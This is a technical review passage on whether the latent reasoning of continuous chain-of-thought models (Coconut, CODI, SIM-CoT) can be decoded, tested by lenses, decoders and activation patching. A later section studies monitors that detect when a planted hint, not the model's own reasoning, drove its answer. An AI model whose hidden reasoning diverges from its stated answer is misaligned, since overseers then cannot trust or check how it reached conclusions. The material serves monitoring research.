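Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested points inside the convex hull of the token embeddings by running Soft Thinking on the pretrained models QwQ-32B, Qwen2-1.5B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Every 50 steps, they replaced the current mixture with the embedding of its highest-weighted token and compared the resulting hidden states with those from the mixture. The cosine similarity, averaged over layers, steps and problems, was 0.996 for QwQ-32B and 0.998 for Qwen2-1.5B. In the middle layers of QwQ-32B, the token distributions were also almost identical.

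The mixtures were already nearly single tokens. The entropy of their weights averaged 0.18 nats for QwQ-32B and 0.10 for Qwen2-1.5B. In a mixture of two tokens, those values correspond to one token having about 96% and 98% of the weight, respectively. Replacing such a mixture with its main token changes the input very little, so the hidden states should be similar. The experiment also doesn't compare this replacement with a real change of token. Using the embedding of the second-ranked token would show how far the cosine similarity falls when the model receives a different token.

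A stricter version gives the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report that the middle layers still produce nearly the same states as for the top token alone. The top token now has the same weight in the input as the others, so something else must make the model favour it. The earlier text is a likely cause, because it led the model to rank that token first and the middle layers can attend to it again.

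Equal mixtures change what the model writes next. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, QwQ-32B scored 97.1% with ordinary decoding and 94.0% with equal mixtures of three tokens, while its average output rose from 4,326 to 5,388 tokens per problem. If the model treated each mixture exactly as its top token, the results should have been much closer.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the middle-layer result to entropy collapse, a tendency of pretrained models to settle on one token in their last layers. They fed equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens to Pythia-1B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. In the fully trained model, the entropy of the logit lens distribution falls sharply in the final layers, however many tokens are in the mixture. With random weights, the entropy stays near its maximum, and it falls gradually as pretraining proceeds.

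This is good evidence that pretraining makes the final predictions more confident. It doesn't show that the model has picked one token from the mixture, because the last layer predicts the next token. A model could combine "red" and "blue" into a single representation of colour and then confidently predict "paint". A test for a choice would have to check whether the prediction matches what the model predicts after "red" alone or after "blue" alone.

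*DiscoLoop* (2026) provides evidence against nearest-token behaviour in looped models, which pass a hidden state through the same layers several times. The experiment replaced the hidden state between loops with the clean embedding of its top-scoring token. From this test, *DiscoLoop* concludes that the mismatch between hidden states and embeddings is a main cause of the model's failure to generalise. The replacement would have made no difference if the model already processed the hidden state as its top-scoring token.

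The mismatch mattered most for entities that appeared in training only as the end points of facts, never as a middle step. Training never pushed the intermediate hidden states for those entities to line up with their embeddings. Coconut and CODI also lack a loss that compares a latent with an embedding, though their written steps may align the two indirectly.

None of these experiments used Coconut or CODI latents. Those latents can lie outside the hull, and the later layers have learned to process them during training. A direct test would replace a latent with the embedding of its nearest token, scaled to the latent's norm, and check whether the later latents and the answer stay the same.

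### What a tuned lens can add

The tuned lens, which corrects lower-layer readouts, is an obvious tool to try on latents that the logit lens can't read. For each layer $\ell$ it learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that adjust the hidden state before the usual readout:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(U \, \text{Norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\right)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the distribution at layer $\ell$ matches the model's last-layer distribution at the same position. The last layer needs no adjustment, so the tuned lens and the logit lens are the same there. A tuned lens can reveal a value in a middle layer, but it can't extract anything more than the logit lens from the last-layer vector that Coconut and CODI feed back.

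Informal, unreviewed experiments on a public CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B give mixed evidence on whether latents are structured like ordinary text. A tuned lens trained on ordinary text decoded numbers at some latents that the plain logit lens missed, which suggests that latents and text share much of their structure. A lens trained on the latents themselves did worse and failed on ordinary text, so the two also seem to differ.

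Both results have simpler explanations. The lens trained on latents gave nearly the same readout at the middle layers as at the last layer, but it was trained to reproduce the last layer's readout. If the last layer shows 8 and 16, a well-trained lens should show them at a middle layer too, even when that layer holds something else. A small training set may also have led to overfitting.

The extra number that the text-trained lens found is doubtful too. The experiment used the team problem (3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24) and counted 10 as the final answer, but the answer is 24. The 10 could be a wrong calculation, such as 8 + 2, or a common number with no role in the computation. Changing the problem's numbers and checking whether the 10 changes to match would help distinguish these explanations.

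### Training a decoder for each latent

*SIM-CoT* changes the model so that each latent has a written counterpart. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe the version that builds on CODI. It keeps CODI's three losses and adds a second model, the auxiliary decoder, which learns to reconstruct written step $s_k$ from latent $z_k$. The extra loss is in effect

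$$L_{\text{explain}} = -\sum_k \log p_{\text{decoder}}(s_k \mid z_k)$$

The decoder produces a complete equation, such as "8 × 2 = 16", instead of a list of separate tokens. The equation includes the operator, which the logit lens almost never shows. The decoder can also use directions that the output layer hardly weights, so the latents don't have to be close to any token embedding.

The supervision has little effect on accuracy. With Llama 3.2 1B, Ferreira and colleagues measured GSM8K accuracy of 56.1% for SIM-CoT and 55.5% for CODI. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with written explanations, SIM-CoT scored 64.4% and CODI scored 66.4%.

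The decoder reads latents from a SIM-CoT model, which were trained so that the decoder could produce the written steps from them. It can't be used to read an existing CODI model. The decoder is also a language model trained on many written solutions, so it may turn a latent that holds only 16 into a plausible "8 × 2 = 16". Changing only the 16 in the latent and decoding it again would show how much of the equation comes from the vector.

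Ferreira and colleagues tested whether latent readouts help detect when a hint has changed a model's answer. They added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and fine-tuned the models to often rely on it. They then trained classifiers to detect its influence, some of which used text that the logit lens or the SIM-CoT decoder had produced from the latents.

Classifiers trained on this text performed about as well as the best alternative on arithmetic, but not on the common-sense questions. That alternative was a probe on the model's activations at the answer. Only certain steps can lead to a given arithmetic answer, so a readout that doesn't fit the answer can reveal the hint. Many explanations can support the same common-sense answer, so there are fewer mismatches to find.

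### Building latents from the vocabulary

Deng and colleagues prevent drift by building latents from vocabulary embeddings instead of feeding back raw hidden states. With non-negative weights that add up to 1, every latent stays inside the convex hull of those embeddings, and the weights show how much each token contributes. If the model feeds back 70% "8" and 30% "6", a reader can see exactly what the next position received.

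The weights have to be saved when the model produces them, because the vector alone doesn't determine them. In 768 dimensions, any point in the hull can be written as a mixture of at most 769 embeddings, but with GPT-2's vocabulary, many different mixtures usually give the same point. Working backwards from the vector could therefore produce a list of tokens that the model never used.

Knowing which tokens are mixed into a vector also doesn't show how the model uses them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that many mixtures in Soft Thinking combine punctuation marks or unrelated tokens, such as "(" with "{". These mixtures reflect uncertainty about formatting rather than a choice between lines of reasoning.

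*DiscoLoop* turns the hidden state into token probabilities, averages the token embeddings using those probabilities as weights, and adds this mixture back to the hidden state through a learned gate. The next loop gets a cleaner version of the most likely tokens without losing the rest of the state. A reader who looks only at the mixture will miss whatever else the hidden state carries.

In *A\*-Thought-V2* (2026), latents learn to predict a spread of vocabulary tokens taken from the written steps they replace. Their entropy is higher than at text positions, which the paper attributes mainly to the broad training targets. High entropy in such a model is therefore a sign that training worked. In a PCA plot of hidden states, the latents also cluster apart from most of the text, even though each is trained to predict a distribution over ordinary tokens.

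### Learning a space that a decoder can read

Ouali and colleagues first train a model to compress a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, together called a code, and a decoder to turn the code back into text. They then train a second model to generate such codes from the question alone. Because every code in the decoder's training comes from a written solution, the decoder can return whole equations even though the vectors never need to resemble token embeddings.

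Drift here is the distance between a generated code and the codes that the decoder has learned to decode. Ouali and colleagues measure its effect by comparing two answers obtained from the same vectors, one given directly by the reasoning model and one taken from the solution the decoder writes out. In their basic setting, the direct answers are right 47.1% of the time and the decoded ones 53.2%. They attribute the gap to small errors in the generated codes, which the decoder can correct as it writes.

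With 32 vectors instead of 8, the decoder could reproduce 99.4% of solutions exactly, up from 96.8%, but direct accuracy fell to 25.4% and decoded accuracy to 32.3%. Across 66 versions of the compression model, the exact reproduction rate had a correlation of −0.12 with decoded accuracy. A decoder's success on codes made from real solutions therefore poorly predicts how well it will read the codes that a model generates.

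Ouali and colleagues improved their results by corrupting the training data. They replaced 30% of the input tokens with random ones, added noise to half of the codes and sometimes removed parts of a code. This taught the decoder to give the same solution for nearby codes. Without any corruption, decoded accuracy was 49.4%.

This tolerance makes the readout more useful but harder to trust. The gap between decoded and direct accuracy is 7.0 points for a decoder that sees only a code made from equations, and 13.5 points for one that also sees the question and writes prose. The second decoder may be solving part of the problem itself, although the gap is only 3.8 points when the code is made from prose. Pairing a code with the wrong question would show how much the code and the question each contribute.

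### Models that never learn from written steps

Shen and colleagues' ablation suggests that the readability of Coconut and CODI may depend on their training on written solutions. The little evidence on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining comes from looped models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who read a looped model through its vocabulary and found little sign of step-by-step reasoning. The readouts also became less meaningful as the number of loops grew. That model repeats its layers at a single position, so the result may not apply to models that feed back a series of latents.

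The small ProsQA models trained from scratch have readable latents even though they are never trained on a complete written path. Their loss ties latents to the vocabulary in another way. Readability may depend on whether any loss connects latents to tokens, and written steps are only one source of such a loss.

Reinforcement learning can train latents on the correctness of the final answer alone. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues would like to test models trained this way but haven't. If the starting model has already learned to generate text, its latents may begin near the states that produce words and then move away during training, because rewarding only the answer doesn't keep them there. Measuring the highest cosine, the length ratio and the entropy at regular checkpoints would show whether this happens.

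When the readout of such a model is empty, a linear probe can test whether a latent holds a particular value, as Liang and Pan did for modular arithmetic. The probe doesn't need the latent to be near any token, but it does need labelled examples of the value. If a model learned its method without human solutions, we may not know which values to label.

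## Testing whether the decoded value drives the answer

A model that needs its latents may still not use the number that people decode from them. Changing the latent and leaving the question as it is tests this more directly than changing a number in the question, as forward chaining does. Changing the question can't settle this because it changes both the copies of a value that the model uses and the copies it doesn't.

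### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another and checks how the answer changes. In the team problem (3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, 8 + 16 = 24), suppose latent 4 decodes to 16. A suitable donor is the same problem with 4, 6 and 2, where the steps are 4 + 6 = 10, 10 × 2 = 20 and 10 + 20 = 30. The test then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the donor problem and save latent 4.
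2. Run it on the original problem until it has produced its own latent 4.
3. Feed in the saved vector instead.
4. Let the model compute the remaining latents and the answer.

| Answer after patching | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 24 | the model doesn't need this 16, or it has the value elsewhere too |
| 28 | the model adds the donor's 20 to its own 8 |
| 30 | the vector also carries the donor's 10 or its answer |
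| anything else | the patch has disrupted the calculation |

Only an answer of 28 shows that the model uses the decoded value in the way the readout suggests. The donor's own answer has to be different from 28, because otherwise the model could reach 28 by copying that answer.

Patching can also run in the opposite direction. The experimenter changes a number in the question so that the model gives a different answer, then restores a single vector from the original run. If the original answer returns, that vector was enough to override the changed question.

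Overwriting the vector that the model feeds back tests the last-layer readout directly. But later positions can also attend to the lower layers at the position that produced latent 4, and those layers still reflect the original problem. If the answer stays at 24, the 16 may have come from those lower layers.

### Swapping in the same value or a different one

Cywinski and colleagues patched their CODI model on problems like the one about the team, which they made by filling their 20 templates with ten combinations of numbers. They overwrote one latent at a time with either an average of latents from other problems with the same intermediate values, an average from problems with different intermediate values, or a random vector.

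Replacing a latent with an average from problems with the same values did not change accuracy at any position. Using an average from problems with different values lowered accuracy notably, but only at latents 2 and 4 (the third and fifth in the paper's numbering), where the logit lens had shown the two intermediate values.

Comparing the two averages makes this convincing. Both come from real runs and lack the details of the original problem, so general damage from patching should affect them about equally. The drop must therefore come from something that differs between problems with different values.

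That something may not be the intermediate value itself. There are only ten combinations of numbers, so many donors with the same intermediate values probably also have the same three numbers in the question. A vector that held 3 and 5 instead of 8 would pass the test too. Testing donors that reach 8 through 2 + 6 would separate these possibilities.

At the other latents, neither average made a difference. Cywinski and colleagues suggest that these latents may represent a general computation related to mathematics. The averages would preserve anything that general, so the result shows only that the model doesn't need the problem-specific content of any one of these latents.

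Replacing the last two latents with random vectors didn't lower accuracy either. If we count seven latents, numbered from 0, these are latents 5 and 6. The model never receives latent 6 as input, so the result is mainly about latent 5, which the model apparently doesn't need once it has the second value.

### Moving the answer to a predicted value

A drop in accuracy doesn't show what the model does with the wrong value. For a stricter test, Cywinski and colleagues computed an average latent 4 for each possible second value, such as 20. They put each average into problems with a different second value and counted how often the model gave the answer that the new value implies.

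The experiment tested three kinds of patch: one using averages from the same template, one using averages from other templates, and one that also overwrote every layer at that position. Without patching, the model almost never gave the predicted answer. All three kinds made that answer significantly more common, and much more common than a random vector did.

This is the best evidence so far that a CODI model calculates with a value that people can decode. A patch that only disrupted the model would produce a range of wrong answers without favoring 28. The model is also unlikely to be copying an answer from the donors. In the team problem, a second value of 20 can come from 10 × 2, 5 × 4 or 4 × 5, which lead to the answers 30, 25 and 24, so an average over these donors has no single answer to copy. Averages from other templates also worked, which suggests that the value takes a similar form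 in differently worded problems.

But many answers didn't change to the predicted one. Cywinski and colleagues point out that they changed only one vector, while the question still led to the original answer. Averaging may also have blurred the new value. The model could therefore use latent 4 on many more problems than those where the answer changed as predicted, but rely on the question when the two conflict.

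### Averaging out the numbers in the question

Cywinski and colleagues tested how well the latents can determine the answer without relying on the question. They made 50 versions of each template with different numbers, averaged the model's internal activations over these versions, and used the averages in place of the activations for the actual question. This keeps the problem's structure but removes most information about its particular numbers, including anything the model has already calculated from them.

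With the averaged question alone, the model almost never answered correctly. The researchers then put different latents back in:

| Question | Latents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| normal | the problem's own | about 55% |
| averaged | the problem's own | about 20% |
| averaged | averages from problems with the same values | about 20% |
| averaged | averages from problems with different values | almost none |

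The two middle rows suggest that the latents contribute mostly the intermediate values here. Latents averaged over other problems keep these values but almost nothing else about the original problem, and they work just as well as the original problem's own latents.

The gap between 20% and 55% is harder to interpret. The model can do part of the calculation while reading the question, and averaging destroys that work. If a template's last step needs a number from the question, the latents can't supply it. The averaged activations may also be unlike those the model normally processes, which could lower accuracy even when the latents contain everything needed for the answer.

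The experiment shows that the latents and the general structure of the problem are enough for at least a third of the accuracy. But the 55 points can't be divided into 20 from the latents and 35 from the question, because the model may be able to solve some problems by either route and may need both for others.

All three experiments use short problems with exactly two intermediate values and numbers from 1 to 10. Cywinski and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for problems with less obvious steps.

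### When a readable value has no effect

Liang and Pan found a case where the readout and patching give different results. In their small CODI model for modular arithmetic, the intermediate value of a two-step problem is readable at all six positions where the model takes in a latent. With inputs 7, 9 and 3, that value is 14. For the patching test, they changed the second input, then restored the internal state from the original run at one position and one layer at a time.

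| Restored position | Original answer recovered |
|---|---|
| begin-of-thought token (latent 0) | up to 100% |
| latent 1 | about 80% |
| latent 2 | about 70%, in the lower layers |
| latents 3 to 6 | 0% |

Going by this table, the 14 at latents 3 to 6 looks like an unused copy. But in a different test, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the begin-of-thought token, the latents and the end-of-thought token, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Restoring attention to any one of latents 1 to 4 recovered most of the accuracy, while restoring it to only the begin-of-thought or end-of-thought token did not.

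Latents 3 and 4 can therefore supply the value, even though restoring either of them has no effect. Restoring them probably fails because latents 1 and 2 still hold the wrong value in the patched run, and the answer position can read it from there. Restoring the begin-of-thought token works because the model computes every latent after it. A failed patch at a single latent is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use that latent, especially when the same number is readable at several others.

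Patching also confirms that the last input, the 3, bypasses the latents. When Liang and Pan changed that input, restoring the latents never recovered the answer, but restoring the answer position after the second layer always did.

Aswal and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, using pairs of problems with different answers. Instead of counting correct answers, they measured how far a patch restores the original output probabilities:

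$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{patched}})}{\text{KL}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{corrupted}})}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. If the corrupted run is 4 units from the clean run and the patched run is 1 unit away, recovery is 0.75. Negative recovery means the patched run is further from the clean run than the corrupted run is.

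On ProsQA, restoring the latents had almost no effect, while restoring the question's positions had a large one. On arithmetic, restoring a single latent had a small effect. Restoring all of them together had the largest effect of any patch for both Coconut and CODI, even though the question still contained the wrong numbers. So latents can outweigh the question when they are consistent with each other, which may be why Cywinski and colleagues changed only some answers when they changed a single latent. But patching the whole series transfers everything in it, so it can't show that the readable numbers produced the answer.

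Aswal and colleagues also compared the readouts with those of models that never learned latent reasoning. A GPT-2 model trained only to write out its steps showed the same kind of alternation from one position to the next as CODI, though with a different strength and timing. This supports the idea that CODI learned its alternation from the written traces. It also means that a regular pattern in a readout isn't enough to identify how a model reasons.

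### How the latents affect one another

Li and colleagues also studied how a change in one latent spreads through the series. They zeroed latents in Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3-4B. With the same base model, zeroing generally changed Coconut's answers more often than CODI's, and it changed answers from stronger base models less often.

A zero vector is an unusual input, so the researchers tried five alternatives on CODI with Llama. They replaced the latent with an overall average or with the average for its position, and they added random noise to the original latent or to either average. The same latents tended to matter most under all six methods, although the noisier or weaker methods changed fewer answers.

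To measure how the effects spread, they zeroed latent $t$, stopped the latent phase at a later latent $s$, and checked how much the probabilities for the tokens of the correct answer had changed:

$$W_{t,s} = \text{average of } \text{KL}\left(p^{(s)} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{t \leftarrow 0}\right)$$

Here $p^{(s)}$ is the model's output distribution when it answers after latent $s$ with no latents changed, and $p^{(s)}_{t \leftarrow 0}$ is its distribution when latent $t$ is set to zero. The average runs over problems and answer tokens.

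For models that write their steps, at least 60% of the total effect on GSM8K was between neighbouring steps, compared with the 33% expected if the effect were spread evenly over all pairs of six steps. In the latent models, much more of the effect skipped over intermediate latents. Coconut's strongest link often ran from an early latent straight to the last one, while CODI's pattern varied more with the base model.

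Li and colleagues interpret this as information taking long routes through the latents. The result could also have a simpler explanation, because the position that produces the answer can attend to every earlier latent. Zeroing latent 1 could change the answer after latent 5 without changing latent 5 itself. One could distinguish the two explanations by restoring latent 5 to its original value after zeroing latent 1 and checking whether the effect remains.

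These experiments show which latents affect the answer, but not which numbers in those latents affect it. Zeroing a latent that decodes to 16 also removes everything else the latent holds.

The researchers also looked for competing answers in the latents, using yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. They kept questions to which a model gave both answers across samples, and scored each latent by the smaller of the two answers' probabilities. The score was low from the start when the probabilities came from the model's own answer format, as if the model had already chosen. With a separate probe on the latents, it stayed higher until a clear drop at the last latent.

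They conclude that latents keep information about the alternative after the output has settled on an answer. But a probe that can't read a latent will also assign about 50% each to "yes" and "no", which gives the highest possible score. The probe's accuracy at each latent would show whether a high score comes from two competing answers or a poor probe.

### Transferring latents between paired questions

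Ouali and colleagues tested directly whether answers follow the reasoning people can decode. They changed one number in a test question to create a twin with a different answer. In one example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years. The steps are 9 × 2 = 18 and 18 + 3 = 21. In the twin, Ann is 8, so the steps are 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 19.

They ran each model on the twin, saved its latents, and inserted them when running the model on the original question. If the model then answers 19, it is following the twin's latents, and if it answers 21, it is following the original question. The test has 824 question pairs, and the last column of the table covers only those where the model normally answers both questions correctly, so the transferred latents come from a successful run.

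| Model | Keeps original answer | Follows latents | Neither | Follows latents, both normally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 29.5% | 7.3% | 63.2% | 19.2% |
| PCCoT | 20.8% | 27.7% | 51.6% | 62.3% |
| CODI | 19.8% | 31.8% | 48.4% | 68.4% |
| Ouali and colleagues' final model | 15.0% | 37.3% | 47.7% | 76.1% |
| Written steps | 0.2% | 97.2% | 2.5% | 99.9% |

All of these models use Llama 3.2 1B. The last column is the best guide to how much a model relies on its latents because it leaves out pairs where the model miscalculated the twin and so couldn't be expected to give the twin's answer. On the remaining pairs, CODI gives the twin's answer about two thirds of the time and Coconut only a fifth of the time.

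Coconut's result seems to conflict with what Li and colleagues found, which is that zeroing a latent changes Coconut's answers more often than it changes CODI's. But the two teams used different Coconut models, and their tests measure different things. Zeroing a latent can disrupt a calculation that never used its contents, whereas transferring one changes the answer predictably only if the model uses those contents. Replacing latents with averages also had little effect on the Coconut checkpoint that Ouali and colleagues used, which fits their result.

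Ouali and colleagues also decoded the transferred latents for pairs where the edited number changes an intermediate value, such as the 18 that becomes 16. They looked for the twin's values in each latent's top token or, for their own model, in the decoder's text. The last two columns of this table follow from the first three.

| Model | Twin's values readable | Answer follows twin | Both | Follows when readable | Follows when not readable |
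|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 24.8% | 40.3% | 16.1% | 65% | 32% |
| PCCoT | 32.7% | 34.9% | 13.5% | 41% | 32% |
| Coconut | 44.7% | 8.9% | 6.4% | 14% | 5% |
| Ouali and colleagues' final model | 81.5% | 44.1% | 41.8% | 51% | 12% |

Coconut's latents show the twin's values almost twice as often as CODI's do, but Coconut's answers rarely follow those values. Judging the two models by their readouts alone would therefore wrongly suggest that Coconut is the better example of readable reasoning.

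CODI's answer is about twice as likely to follow the twin when the twin's values are readable. This may be partly because easier problems produce both clearer readouts and correct calculations. In 60% of the cases where CODI's answer follows the twin, the top tokens don't show the twin's values, perhaps because the numbers rank just below a formatting marker.

The test transfers the whole series of latents, so if the model then gives the twin's answer, we can't attribute that to one decoded value. The twin's latents could also carry other information about the changed question, such as the new age of 8. A more direct test of the readout would patch only the latents that decode to 16, using donors that reach 16 in other ways.

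### Can a readout reveal that a hint changed the answer?

One reason to read latents is to notice when a model reaches its answer in an unwanted way. In the hint experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, this means the model takes its answer from a remark such as "I think the answer is 1020". They count a hint as decisive if the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it.

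The hints always contained the correct answer, so the monitor had to distinguish answers the model worked out from answers it took from the hint. If the hints had been wrong, the monitor could have flagged every answer that matched the hint, since the model would rarely have given that answer on its own.

The original models were poor subjects for this test, because a correct hint lowered CODI's arithmetic accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. After extra training on questions with hints, CODI scored 94.5% with a hint and 54.4% without one.

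The table gives average scores for the monitors. A score of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 means the monitor always ranks a hint-driven answer above one that isn't. The scores for the familiar datasets are calculated from the reported scores on new datasets and the reported changes.

| Model | Monitor's input | GSM8k | New arithmetic set | ECQA | New question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
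| CODI | answer text only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | logit lens text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | answer text only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | logit lens text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | decoder text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | activations at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

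On GSM8k, the logit lens text adds 0.08 to what a monitor can learn from the answer text alone. Most of that gain disappears on the new arithmetic problems, and the logit lens text adds nothing on the common-sense questions (ECQA). SIM-CoT's decoder is less useful than the logit lens on arithmetic, and on ECQA its output collapses into one uninformative pattern that begins with "People".

Results from a model that writes its steps help explain the difference between the tasks. On arithmetic, the answer contradicted the last written step in 79% of hint-driven cases and 4% of the others. On ECQA, the reasoning did not include the chosen option in 26% of hint-driven cases and 7% of the others. When Ferreira and colleagues created more mismatches by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the monitor's ECQA score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

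A readout can help a monitor even when the decoded value doesn't drive the answer, and it helps most in that case. If the latents show the steps towards 60 and the model answers 1020, the mismatch is evidence that the answer came from somewhere else. But a match doesn't prove that the answer came from the decoded value, since a model can calculate the right value and still copy the hint. A good monitoring score therefore can't replace patching as a test of what drives the answer.

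### A protocol for testing a decoded value

None of these studies runs every check on the same model. A test of whether a readout explains the answer could combine them as follows:

1. Choose problems that the model solves with its own latents but not with average ones. Decode every latent and note each place where the value appears.
2. Pick a new value and write down the answer it should produce before running the model. In the team problem, changing 16 to 20 should give 28. Avoid donors whose own answer is 28.
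3. Take donor latents from several problems that reach the new value through different numbers and wording. Decode each donor latent to confirm that the new value is readable in it.
4. Patch one latent that shows the old value and recompute everything after it. Then patch all the latents that show it, because the model may read the value from any of them.
5. Repeat the test with donors that have the original value, with random vectors of the same length, and with donor latents at positions where the value isn't readable.
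6. Count how often the model gives the predicted answer, the original answer, the donor's answer and anything else.

The readout explains the answer on these problems if the patched model usually gives the predicted answer, patches from donors with the original value don't change the answer, and the other controls rarely produce the predicted answer. These results would explain only the step that uses the value, so showing where the 8 in 8 + 20 comes from requires a separate patch at latent 2.

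If the predicted answer appears on a minority of problems but clearly more often than with the controls, the value influences the answer but the model has other ways to reach it. The evidence for CODI roughly fits this case. If the answer never changes, even with every readable copy patched, the number may still correctly describe what the latent contains, but it shouldn't appear in an explanation of how the model got its answer.
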